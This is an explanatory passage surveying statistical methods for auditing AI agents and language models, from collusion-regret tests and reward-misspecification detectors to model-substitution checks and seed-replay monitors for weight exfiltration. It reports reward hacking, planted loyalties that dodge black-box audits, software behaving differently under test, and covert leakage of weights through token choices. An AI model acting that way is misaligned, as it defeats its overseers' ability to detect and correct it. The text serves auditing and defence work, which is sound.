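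A frozen baseline doesn't absorb drift, but it goes out of date. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks, unexplained changes in the interviewing agent could be as large as the biggest change they saw around a software release. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on a few sudden jumps. A reasonable compromise is to keep the baseline frozen and replace it only after someone has checked the agent's newer choices by other means.

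Comparing an agent with its own past can't reveal a bias that was there from the beginning, and Sharif acknowledges that his method can't detect malicious behaviour that always stays within the baseline. New agents also have no past to compare against. For these, *MI9* (2025), a framework for supervising AI agents, uses a baseline from agents with similar objectives where it can, and otherwise sets cautious thresholds until enough data has accumulated.

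### Agents that are better than their reference

A company usually replaces old purchasing software because it wants better decisions. A more capable agent should therefore depart from the reference policy, and auditors have to determine whether each departure reflects improvement or bias. *MI9* tries to distinguish useful learning from a compromised agent by comparing behaviour only within the same goal. It also checks any goal change the agent declares against the agent's behaviour and other evidence.

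An explanation of how the agent has improved usually predicts where it will depart from the baseline. Suppose A and B miss delivery dates in winter, a quarter of all orders fall in winter, and someone claims that the agent favours C only because of those late deliveries. To raise C's overall share from 33.3% to 40%, the agent would have to pick C for 60% of winter orders and leave its share unchanged for the rest of the year. A share of 40% in every season wouldn't fit the explanation. If the explanation is right, C's excess share should also disappear when the company reruns the agent without access to the delivery records.

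The auditor can also check whether C is better. Suppose 5% of C's deliveries arrive late, compared with 10% for A and B. With a 1% false alarm rate and 90% power, detecting this difference takes about 1,400 orders if C gets 40% of them, twice as many as detecting the tilt. The orders also have to be comparable. If the agent gives C the easy deliveries, C will look punctual even if it isn't. The company can avoid this by assigning some orders at random.

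A language model acting as judge could assess the departures more cheaply, but it may be least reliable for the most capable agents. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compared model-based judges with human experts on tasks that agents had failed. On the same tasks, the judges were more likely to accept a failure as a success when it came from a stronger agent. This bias can be hidden in overall error rates because the judges wrongly accepted only about 12% of failures on tasks that no other agent had solved, compared with 23% to 26% on tasks that at least one had. Stronger agents fail fewer of the tasks that others can solve, so a larger share of their failures are of the kind that judges accept less often.

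### Judging choices by a stated objective

If the reference is worse than the agent, the company may prefer to test directly whether the agent pursues the right objective, which requires different data. Gauthier and colleagues can monitor an agent against a known policy without knowing any payoffs, or against the payoffs of every action, including those not taken, without knowing the policy. They describe the case where neither the policy nor the full set of payoffs is available as an open problem.

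Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, developed the best-known audit of this kind for sellers that set prices by algorithm. Such algorithms can learn to keep prices high without an agreement between the sellers. The audit tests whether a seller could have earned more by consistently replacing some of its prices with others. It doesn't compare the seller's prices with what a competitive seller would have charged, because that depends on the seller's costs and on private information about demand, which a regulator doesn't know.

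Let p_t be the seller's price in round t, x_t(p) the share of customers who would have bought at price p, and c the cost per unit. A remapping σ replaces each price with another one wherever it occurs, such as 60 cents for 66 cents. The *calibrated regret* over T rounds is the average gain from the best remapping:

max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [(σ(p_t) − c) × x_t(σ(p_t)) − (p_t − c) × x_t(p_t)]

If this is close to zero, the seller was responding to the market about as well as its information allowed. The test therefore permits sellers to use private information. A hotel that charges more on weekdays because demand is higher will pass, even if its competitors do the same.

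A weaker measure, *external regret*, compares the seller only with the best single price. In one of Hartline and colleagues' examples, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and customers value each product between 0 and 1. Competitive prices would be about 0.50 and 0.55. Both sellers instead charge 0.66, but the first charges 0.30 to customers it recognises as valuing both products at 0.5 or less. The first seller earns about 0.178 per customer, slightly more than the 0.177 it could earn with any single price, so its external regret isn't positive. But replacing 0.66 with 0.60 would raise its profit to 0.191, and calibrated regret includes this missed profit. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that algorithms without external regret can sustain arbitrarily high prices.

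The log doesn't show what would have happened at other prices, so the seller has to choose prices partly at random and record the probabilities. If the seller posted a price with probability 1/10, the auditor counts each resulting sale as ten, and counts no sales at that price in rounds where the seller posted another one. On average this gives the right demand. The auditor then

1. estimates the gain from each possible replacement of one price by another;
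2. adds up the best replacements to get the calibrated regret at a given cost;
3. repeats this for every plausible cost and keeps the lowest result;
4. adds a margin for error, which is larger if the seller rarely tried some of the prices.

The seller passes if the total is at most twice the target regret r. With k possible prices, a highest price of P, an error probability of α and a probability of at least q for every price in every round, the number of rounds that guarantees a reliable result is

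T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (kP/r)² × (1/q + 1)²

For ten prices up to $1, a target of five cents, a 5% error probability and q = 1%, the formula requires about 6.8 billion rounds. Trying every price 1% of the time could cost the seller up to ten cents a round. Lowering q to 0.1% cuts the maximum cost to one cent a round but raises the requirement to about 665 billion rounds. The formula is a worst-case guarantee, so smaller logs may well be enough in practice.

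Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, removed the requirement to try every price. A seller may have good reasons to avoid some prices, such as preferring $2.99 to $3.00. The refined test assumes that demand at an untried price would have been as high as possible. Since demand doesn't rise with price, the highest it could be is the demand at the nearest lower price the seller used. If the seller used no lower price, the test assumes that everyone would have bought. The seller passes if its regret is low even under these assumptions. The formula for T stays the same, except that q now covers only the prices in use. The test still needs so many rounds that Hartline, Wang and Zhang consider it best suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

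They also found that a regulator who knows little about costs may miss excessive prices. They simulated two sellers with the same costs as before, 0.1 and 0.2, for a million rounds. Both sellers used Q-learning, a common trial-and-error learning method, and usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65 instead of the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. At the first seller's true cost of 0.1, its estimated regret was about 0.012, so it would fail an audit with a threshold of 0.006. If the regulator also considers a cost of 0.3 plausible, the estimate falls to about 0.003 and the seller passes.

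More data wouldn't solve this, because the exact regret is also low at a cost of about 0.25. The seller hadn't lied about its costs either, because the algorithm used the true figure. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a survey, notes that inspecting such an algorithm's code would reveal no intent to collude. Hartline and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable for the market, and that third-party algorithms record the costs entered into them.

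A purchasing company faces the same problem if its objective is vague. Suppose C charges $3 more per order and delivers a day sooner. If the company never said what a day is worth, the auditor can justify any number of orders to C by assuming a day is worth more than $3. The company has to set the weights on price and delivery time before the audit.

Even with exact weights, the auditor can't detect this purchasing agent's initial preference from the objective alone. When all three suppliers are equally good, replacing C with A gains nothing, so the calibrated regret is zero even if C gets every order. To find a preference among equally good options, the auditor still needs a reference policy or a rule for breaking ties.

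An auditor with access to the algorithm itself may not need a log. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) query frozen pricing policies to map how each set of prices leads to the next. Some features of the map, such as how many sets of prices lead directly to those where the sellers eventually settle, correlate strongly with a standard profit-based measure of collusion. Hartline and colleagues are sceptical of testing algorithms on artificial inputs, because there are too many inputs to test and because software can behave differently under test, as Volkswagen's did in emissions tests.

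An audit of real sales avoids that problem, but it covers only what happened. If a seller flips a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one and gets the competitive one, the seller passes. Hartline and colleagues accept this limitation and prove that no audit based only on observable data could avoid it.

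## Experiments with agents known to depart from the intended policy

Researchers can measure how well an audit works by running it on agents with known faults. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early test of this kind in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using a benchmark called Polynomaly. The auditor receives a trusted policy whose performance is acceptable but not optimal, and must classify another policy as acceptable or problematic without seeing how well that policy performs its intended task.

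The policies came from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Pan and colleagues deliberately rewarded something slightly different from what they wanted. In one traffic simulation, cars join a highway from a ramp, and the agent controls the acceleration of some of them. The goal is a short average commute, but the agent is rewarded for high average speed. Small neural networks learn to merge by slowing the other cars a little. Larger ones stop their car on the ramp, so the many cars on the highway keep their speed while the people in the stopped car never arrive. A second traffic simulation has a road that narrows from four lanes to one.

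The COVID simulation models an epidemic in a population resembling Austin, Texas. Each day the agent tightens, loosens or keeps the social distancing rules, which have five stages. Its reward covers health and the economy but omits political consequences. Agents with larger networks impose strict rules before many signs of infection are visible. This keeps both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but the public might not accept it.

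Polynomaly has 74 policies in five tasks, and 38 of them are problematic. One of the researchers labelled the policies by comparing their true rewards, and the team left out the ambiguous ones.

### Comparing actions

The detectors let the unknown policy act and, at regular intervals, compare the probabilities that the two policies give to each action in the state the unknown policy has reached. Each traffic policy gets five runs of 270 steps with a comparison every ten steps, for a total of 135 comparisons. Each COVID policy gets 32 runs of 200 steps with a comparison at every step, for a total of 6,400.

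Pan and colleagues used two measures of distance. If P and Q are the two distributions over actions and M is their average, then

Jensen–Shannon divergence = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Hellinger distance = ½ Σ (√P − √Q)²

Many textbooks call the second measure the squared Hellinger distance. Both measures stay finite when the agent takes an action that the trusted policy never takes, whereas the KL divergence becomes infinite. For the purchasing agent, both are about 0.0024, a quarter of its KL divergence of 0.0097. Small differences always give roughly this ratio, so the two measures tend to rank policies in the same order. A detector then summarises each policy by its mean distance over all comparisons or by the range (the largest distance minus the smallest).

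The main measure of success is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots a test's power against its false alarm rate at each threshold. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy gets a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 50% on average, and a perfect detector gets 100%.

| Task and flaw in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
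|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging: wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81% | 81% | 76% |
| Merging: speed measured only near the ramp | 16 (9) | 75% | 75% | 57% |
| Merging: speed instead of commute time | 23 (7) | 53% | 55% | 71% |
| Narrowing road: wrong weights | 12 (9) | 89% | 89% | 74% |
| COVID: political cost omitted | 13 (6) | 45% | 60% | 88% |

None of these detectors works on every task. The two means do well on the narrowing road but hardly better than guessing on the task where cars stop on the ramp. For COVID, only the range does well, perhaps because the problematic policies depart from the reference mainly when they tighten the rules early, and averaging over 200 days dilutes that difference.

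The experiments also use very few policies. The COVID task has only 6 × 7 = 42 pairs of a problematic and an acceptable policy, so reversing one pair changes the AUROC by 2.4 points. A detector that scored these policies at random would reach an AUROC of 88% about one time in ninety. Reaching 88% is therefore fairly good evidence that a detector works if it was the only one tested, but weaker evidence if it was the best of several.

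Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F-1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of problematic policies that are flagged. On the first merging task, all three detectors score 0.824, the same score an auditor would get by flagging all ten policies.

More data probably wouldn't have helped, because the detectors could already read the policies' action probabilities directly, whereas the purchasing auditor has to infer them from choices. With the same access, the purchasing auditor would need only one order to learn that the agent picks C with probability 0.4. The detectors failed on some tasks because distance from the trusted policy doesn't reliably indicate harm. An acceptable policy may differ a lot from a mediocre reference because it is better, and a harmful one may differ only slightly.

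*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) avoids part of this problem by comparing the reward an agent collects with its performance on the true objective, and it combines this comparison with several other anomaly scores. But Polynomaly withholds the true objective because people may rarely or never observe it in applications such as traffic control.

### Similar actions can lead to different states

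*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example where comparing actions misses most of the harm. An agent doses insulin for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and its reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. It learns to give only slightly less insulin than the reference policy, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range.

The *occupancy measure* captures this difference. It is the distribution of the states an agent visits together with the actions it takes there. For a policy π, state s and action a,

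μ(s, a) = (1−γ) × E[Σ γᵗ × 1{state s and action a at step t}]

The sum runs over all steps from t = 0. The number γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1−γ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as a discounted time-average of the agent's visits.

Suppose the purchasing agent can also sign an exclusive contract that sends all orders to C for the rest of a 100-week budget. The reference policy signs in 1% of the weeks in which no contract is in force, and the agent in 2%. The total variation distance between their weekly decisions is only 0.01, but the agent has an 87% chance of signing by the end of the budget, compared with 63% for the reference policy. If both send C a third of the orders in weeks without a contract, C's expected share over the whole budget rises from 58% to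 72%. An auditor who tests only the individual orders would find no difference, because the agent places each order as the reference policy would in the same situation.

Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to study agents trained on a flawed reward minus a penalty for choosing actions differently from the reference. They prove that for any penalty in a broad class, including those that use the KL divergence, there is an environment where a policy improves its penalised score while doing worse than the reference at the real objective.

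They also tested both kinds of penalty in practice. For each kind, they trained five agents at each of a range of strengths and measured the agents' true reward. The table gives the median for the best version and strength of each penalty. Higher numbers are better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Simulation | Reference policy | No penalty | Penalty on action differences | Penalty on occupancy differences |
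|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Limiting action differences prevented a collapse in all four simulations, and in traffic it worked nearly as well as limiting occupancy differences. But for insulin, no strength of this limit produced a better policy than the reference, and for the pandemic the gain was only about the size of the variation between training runs. Limiting occupancy differences cut the shortfall for insulin by about a third. These experiments test how to train an agent, so they don't measure how many runs an auditor would need to detect a bad one. They suggest that the states an agent reaches are often a better guide to harm than its actions alone.

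### What the audit should compare

An audit can include both, because the KL divergence between two occupancy measures splits into two parts:

KL(occupancy) = KL(states visited) + average KL(actions in the states the agent visits)

Polynomaly's mean detectors measure something like the second part and leave out the first. An auditor who reruns the reference policy on the agent's own orders does the same, and so misses an agent that makes its orders urgent by reordering late.

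If two policies' occupancy measures match exactly, both parts are zero. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) proves that such policies visit the same states and choose actions with the same probabilities there. They may still behave differently in states that neither visits.

Comparing occupancy takes more work because the reference policy has to act for whole runs, where its own choices affect the situations it faces next. Contexts saved from the agent's log can't show this, so the company needs to either use a simulator or randomly assign similar offices to the agent and the old software.

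There may also be too many states to count. Laidlaw and colleagues train a classifier to tell which of the two policies a state-action pair came from. With ideal training, its output equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancy measures. In the insulin simulation, they found that the output closely approximated the exact value. An auditor could train such a classifier on some runs and test it on others. If it couldn't tell the policies apart on the new runs, that would be some evidence that they match, though a weak classifier would also fail.

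The auditor has to count runs rather than steps. In the contract example, a 100-week budget contains at most one signing. To distinguish signing rates of 63% and 87% with a 1% false alarm rate and 90% power, the auditor needs about 45 separate budgets, however many orders each one contains.

The choice of distance also affects which departures the audit detects. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend the χ² divergence. For supplier shares, it can be estimated by dividing Pearson's chi-squared statistic by the number of orders and correcting for chance variation. The χ² divergence gives much more weight than the KL divergence to states that the reference rarely visits. If the agent spends 1% of its time in a state where the reference spends 0.001%, that state adds 10 to the χ² divergence but only 0.07 to the KL divergence. But a few extreme estimates can dominate the result, so Laidlaw and colleagues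 discarded the top and bottom 1% when estimating it.

If the available logs rarely cover the states a policy would visit, the auditor can run extra trials to fill the gaps. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* chooses these trials by how closely the old and new data together would match the policy's occupancy measure.

An agent that uses tools or places orders changes the situations it will face later, so the auditor has to check both its choices and the situations they lead to. When a chatbot gives one answer to each prompt, its answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next, so comparing its answers with those of its reference copy doesn't miss any such effect.

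### A small effect that the auditor planted

An audit is easier if the auditor can choose the outcome to measure before the agent's training begins. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) uses this approach to check whether a company trains its language model on users' uploaded documents after promising not to.

The auditor uploads documents that contain a rare marker and asks the model to insert an odd pattern, such as a string of capital letters, whenever the marker appears. The auditor gives better feedback to answers that include the pattern. If the company trains on the documents and the feedback, the model should become slightly more likely to produce the pattern when the marker appears. The model has little chance to learn this connection if the company leaves the documents out.

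For each of two datasets, Chen and colleagues trained 100 policies separately, 50 with the planted documents, which made up 1% of the data, and 50 without them. They showed each policy pairs of new documents, one with the marker and one without, and measured how much the marker raised the pattern's log probability. Each policy's score was the average increase over all pairs.

On question answering, the typical effect was about 0.08, which makes the pattern about 8% more probable. Someone reading individual answers would be unlikely to notice this. The aggregate scores had an AUROC of 0.756, and the test detected 67% of the violating policies at a false alarm rate of up to 10%. On meeting summaries, the AUROC was 0.762 and the test detected 60%. These detection rates are imprecise because there were only 50 policies of each kind, and the reported intervals were 33% to 77% for question answering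 and 43% to 71% for summaries.

Testing each policy on more documents might not help much. For question answering, the detection rate hardly changed as the false alarm rate rose from 1% to 10%. Chen and colleagues conclude that some policies picked up a strong signal while others were indistinguishable from compliant ones. Testing on more documents would measure a policy's score more precisely, but it can't reveal an effect that the policy's training didn't produce. The separate models used to predict feedback had learned a much stronger preference for the pattern, and only 17% to 23% of it reached the final policies. When the planted examples made up 0.1% of the data, the effect almost vanished.

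An outside auditor would also have trouble setting the threshold. Chen and colleagues set it from the scores of their 50 compliant policies, but a real auditor doesn't have 50 compliant copies of a company's model. Even with the right threshold, a flag may be weak evidence. On question answering, 87% of flags would be correct if half of all companies broke their promise, but only about 26% would be if 5% of companies did.

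### Attacks that the detector has not seen

A group of agents can also do something that no single member's record would reveal. *SwarmReconGuard* (Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya, 2026) simulates groups of 10 to 10,000 users of a city's online service. Each user sends only three valid requests, so none looks suspicious, but an attacker who controls many users can divide up the work and map the service's ticket numbers, permit records and diagnostic information. The users follow scripts, which made it possible to simulate far more of them than if they had been language model agents.

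The detectors used only the requests and responses. Tavakkoli and colleagues fitted them to ordinary traffic and two kinds of attack, then tested them on 440 new runs that also included five kinds of attack not used in the fitting. In some of these new attacks, the attackers slowed down, copied popular requests or hid among ordinary users. The researchers set the alarm thresholds from 299 separate runs of ordinary traffic, aiming for a 1% false alarm rate.

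One detector used the likelihood ratio between the known attacks and ordinary traffic. It caught all 80 runs with known attacks and raised no false alarms in 160 ordinary runs, but caught only 3% of the 200 runs with unfamiliar attacks. A CUSUM detector, which adds up evidence over time, caught 75% of the known attacks and 20.5% of the unfamiliar ones, with two false alarms.

In a separate offline analysis, Tavakkoli and colleagues left out one kind of attack at a time, fitted the detectors on the rest, and tested them on the kind left out. A detector that combined several signals caught 39.3% of the attacks it had not seen, with a false alarm rate of 4.46%. That is better than 3%, but part of the gain may come from accepting more false alarms. The researchers also had much less ordinary traffic for setting the detection thresholds in this analysis, so the two results aren't directly comparable.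 Both are far below the near-perfect results on known attacks.

These results also show why an AUROC can't replace a detection rate. On unfamiliar attacks, the likelihood-ratio detector had an AUROC of 0.748, almost the same as the 0.756 in the document experiment. Yet it caught 3% of the attacks, while the document test caught 67% of violations. The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including those that produce too many false alarms to be useful. An auditor should therefore ask for the detection rate at a false alarm rate the company can accept.

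More activity gave some detectors more evidence. A version of CUSUM that combined several signals was ineffective against groups of 100 users or fewer, but it caught 31% of attacks by 1,000 users and 86% of attacks by 10,000, with no false alarms at the largest size. The simpler CUSUM didn't improve steadily, catching 53% of attacks with 100 users, 34% with 1,000 and 57% with 10,000.

Adding more kinds of evidence didn't always help either. One signal measured how users divided the service's records among themselves, a plausible sign of coordination. Removing it from the combined detector raised the AUROC from 0.674 to 0.842. Better signals can't help if the attackers' requests have exactly the same distribution as ordinary traffic. In that case, Tavakkoli and colleagues suggest changing the service itself, for example by requiring stronger authorisation or revealing less in each response.

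An auditor who can list the possible outcomes needs few extra orders to run a test without naming one. The problem is harder when nobody knows what belongs on the list. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that audits using only a model's inputs and outputs missed a narrow planted loyalty when the auditor didn't know whom it favoured.

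## Experiments comparing a language model with its reference copy

An auditor who doesn't know whom a model might favour can still run a trusted copy on the same prompts and compare the answers. Developers use such comparisons to find out whether further training has changed a model in unintended ways. Customers use them to check whether a company selling access to a model is running that model or a cheaper one.

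### Betting on the difference between scores

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed a test that works while the answers are still coming in. Both models answer each prompt, and an automatic scorer rates each answer between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network φ studies the earlier scores and learns to give higher values to scores that are typical of the original model. After each prompt, the test multiplies its running score by

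(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

where b is the original model's rating, b′ is the new model's and ε is the tolerance. If the models behave identically and ε is zero, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, so the bet is fair and the running score is an e-process. An alarm at 20 therefore limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%.

With a positive ε, the test accepts any new model against which no permitted network could gain more than ε per prompt on average. Dividing by e^ε cancels such gains, because 1 + ε is never more than e^ε. The largest average gain a permitted network could make is a measure of the distance between the two models, and it can't exceed the total variation distance between their two sets of ratings. If the rating were 1 for an order to supplier C and 0 for any other order, the tilted purchasing agent would be at most 0.067 from the reference policy.

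Richter and colleagues trained three small models, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, on unsafe answers to remove their safety behaviour, producing ten altered checkpoints of each. They tested every checkpoint for toxicity 48 times, with up to 2,000 prompts per test. For Llama 3, the test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for those further away. They also compared each original model with itself in 24 tests, using different random seeds and up to 4,000 prompts per test. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%, or at most one false alarm per model.

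To choose a tolerance, the researchers changed Llama 3's sampling settings, such as the *temperature*, which controls how random its choices are, and measured a distance of 0.0038 from its original behaviour. They then trained Llama 3 on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity. The test flagged all five resulting models every time at low tolerances like this one. One of them, trained to describe code and detect stereotypes, became more toxic than a version of Llama 3 that other developers had trained to refuse less.

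For translation quality, the tolerance was 0.0072, which is how far Llama 3's ratings shift when the prompt includes worked examples. A different model that translates much better exceeded this tolerance in nearly all tests after 100 prompts. The test is meant to detect any change in the ratings, including an improvement.

A tolerance such as 0.0038 is harder to interpret than a two-point tilt towards C. The estimated distance depends on how much data the network has learned from, and for two of the altered Llama 3 checkpoints it was still growing when the researchers ran out of prompts. An auditor should therefore measure the tolerance with the same network and amount of data as the test. The test also can't detect anything the ratings leave out. Richter and colleagues warn that it isn't designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, which appear only in response to a rare trigger.

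A negative result under one setting may not hold under others. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers to test questions looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of its training advice was harmful. They changed noticeably only at 90%. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Kaplan's method could detect shifts of a few percentage points and found no difference between two samples from one model, so the negative result with reasoning on was not due to weak statistics. An auditor has to run the comparison under every setting that users will have.

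### Comparing the text itself

A test can also compare the answers directly, without a scorer. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which compares how similar answers are within each model and between models:

MMD = average similarity of two reference answers + average similarity of two provider answers − 2 × average similarity of a reference answer and a provider answer

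The two answers in each pair respond to the same prompt, and their similarity is the number of positions where both have the same *token* (a word or piece of a word). If the two models have the same distribution, the test's expected result is zero. The auditor estimates how large a result chance could produce by comparing the reference with itself many times, or by repeatedly shuffling the answers between the two groups.

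Counting partial matches helps because two long answers are almost never identical. But this measure treats each position separately, so the MMD is zero if two models have the same token frequencies at every position, even if they combine the tokens differently.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, with an average of ten answers per prompt from each model. At a 5% false alarm rate, the median power was 77.4% across several kinds of change. These included watermarking and *quantisation*, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory and computation. The test had much less power to distinguish 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

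They then audited 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Both 16-bit and 32-bit weights are common, so a service failed only if its answers differed from those of both versions. Eleven services failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One company's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. A failure doesn't reveal the cause or necessarily mean worse answers. On a programming test, the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

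A newer audit, in *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where a model tends to repeat its own characteristic mistakes. It found 7 of 28 services on six platforms inconsistent with their references. Auditors can also save money by using prompts for which two tokens are about equally likely, since even a slight change in the model can alter the answer. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that such prompts make an audit 30 times cheaper than existing methods.

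Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, got much weaker results from the MMD test. For smaller models with 8-bit weights, its power stayed below 20% even when the quantised model wrote every answer. The test did better on larger models, but if the quantised model wrote only 20% of the answers, the power fell to about 5%, no better than flagging services at random. The two papers don't necessarily conflict, because the median of 77.4% also covers 4-bit weights and watermarks, which are probably easier to detect than 8-bit weights.

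Mixing is effective because it shrinks every difference in frequency. If the substitute writes a fifth of the answers, each difference is a fifth as large, and the auditor needs about 25 times as many answers, since the number needed usually grows with the inverse square of the difference. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) finds that if the substitute's answers stand out clearly, the number of queries needed grows only in proportion to the inverse of the substitute's share. Here too, the auditor has to count independent calls to the service, not tokens.

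*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs one answer per prompt from the service and 100 from the reference model. The auditor scores each answer by finding each token's rank in the reference model's list of likely next tokens and averaging the logarithms of these ranks. If the service runs the reference model, the score of its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 100 reference scores, so over many prompts the percentiles of the service's scores should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

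The auditor can use ordinary prompts without repeating any, which makes it harder for a dishonest provider to recognise the audit and answer it with the right model. But the auditor needs a local copy with accessible token probabilities, so the test works only for models with published weights. Zhu and colleagues averaged each test's power over substituted shares from 0 to 100%. For Gemma with 4-bit weights, average power was 0.39 for the rank test and 0.21 for MMD. For Gemma and Mistral with 8-bit weights, it was below 0.1 for both tests.

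### Honest services that differ from the reference

A service can also fail a test for harmless reasons. In Zhu and colleagues' audit of commercial services, the MMD test flagged one provider's version of Mistral every time because a space was missing at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position. When they put the space back, the test flagged the service only 21% of the time. Cai and colleagues also found large differences between copies of the same model running on different software. Even when they set the models to always choose the most likely token, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies.

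The auditor can treat all legitimate settings as part of the null hypothesis, but this reduces the tests' power. *API-TAIL* (2026) generated reference answers under 16 to 19 configurations, which varied in temperature, standard instructions and repetition penalty, and set each test's threshold high enough for all of them. The MMD and rank tests then had no measurable power to detect a service that used a substitute model for 10% of 200 short answers.

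The paper's own test is based on the fact that a setting usually affects all the answers, while a substitute used only part of the time affects only some. It first scores each answer by how unlikely it is under the reference model compared with a typical answer, in standard deviations. It then finds the temperature at which the answers as a group look normal, and counts those that still score above three.

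With 200 requests, this test detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. On 26 services believed to be honest, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its developer, the test never detected 10% substitution, even with 400 requests. The test accepts a wide range of honest behaviour, and the substitute's behaviour probably fell within that range.

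### Checking each token against the reference's own draw

All these tests treat the model's random choices as noise. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes most of this noise by fixing the *seed*, the number from which a computer generates its random draws.

If the purchasing company's reference policy chooses suppliers by rolling a die and the auditor knows every roll, each order has exactly one correct supplier. An agent that sends C 40% of the orders instead of a third must choose the wrong supplier in at least 6.7% of orders, which is the total variation distance between the policies. If the auditor can replay the reference perfectly, a single wrong choice proves that the agent isn't following it. The auditor has a 90% chance of finding one within 34 orders, whereas detecting the difference by counting C's orders takes 670.

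Replaying a language model doesn't always reproduce its output exactly, because computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the hardware and on how many other requests the machine is handling. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model outputs. In DiFR's experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched. If honest replays disagreed on 2% of purchasing orders, the auditor would need about 140 orders, still only a fifth of the original number.

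To choose a token, the model scores every candidate, and the sampling program adds a random number to each score and picks the candidate with the highest total. An auditor who knows the seed can add the same random numbers to the reference copy's scores. DiFR subtracts the total for the provider's token from the highest total. The result is zero if the tokens match, small if rounding could explain the mismatch, and large if the provider probably did something else. The auditor caps extreme values and averages the results over many tokens.

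This method distinguished 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting a subtler change, storing the model's working memory in 8 bits, took roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. An auditor without the seed can average how improbable the returned tokens are under the reference model, but this takes about five to ten times as many samples for some changes, including quantisation. A dishonest provider can also defeat that measure by adjusting the temperature until the average looks right, a trick that didn't work against DiFR.

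An auditor who knows the seed can also detect changes that no comparison of distributions can. A provider that uses the wrong seed still draws from exactly the right distribution, but most of its random choices no longer match the prescribed ones. DiFR detected this within a few hundred tokens. Even a cryptographically undetectable watermark would have to change some of the prescribed tokens.

The auditor needs the model's weights, the seed and the provider's exact sampling procedure. If the weights are secret, only the model's owner can run the check. If a service runs an open model but doesn't let customers set the seed, they can ask for answers at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token and the seed doesn't matter. But a dishonest provider could use the right model only for those requests.

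Variation among trusted runs limits this method too. Karvonen and colleagues used trusted runs to set their thresholds. When these runs included several kinds of hardware, the standard version of the test could no longer detect a sampling temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 for one of the three models.

### Looking for stolen weights in ordinary answers

An attacker who controls a server could leak the model's weights through its answers by encoding a few bits at a time in the choice between plausible tokens. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) turned the seed check into a continuous monitor for such leaks. The model's owner replays each response on a trusted machine, and an e-process tracks the evidence that mismatches occur in more responses than they would on an honest server.

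The number of responses with a mismatch isn't informative enough, because between 41% and 87% of honest responses contained at least one. The monitor therefore also uses the gap between the two leading tokens. Rounding often changes which token ranks first when the gap is small, but rarely when it is wide. The monitor runs seven bets, each counting the responses that have a mismatch with a gap above a different threshold, and averages their scores.

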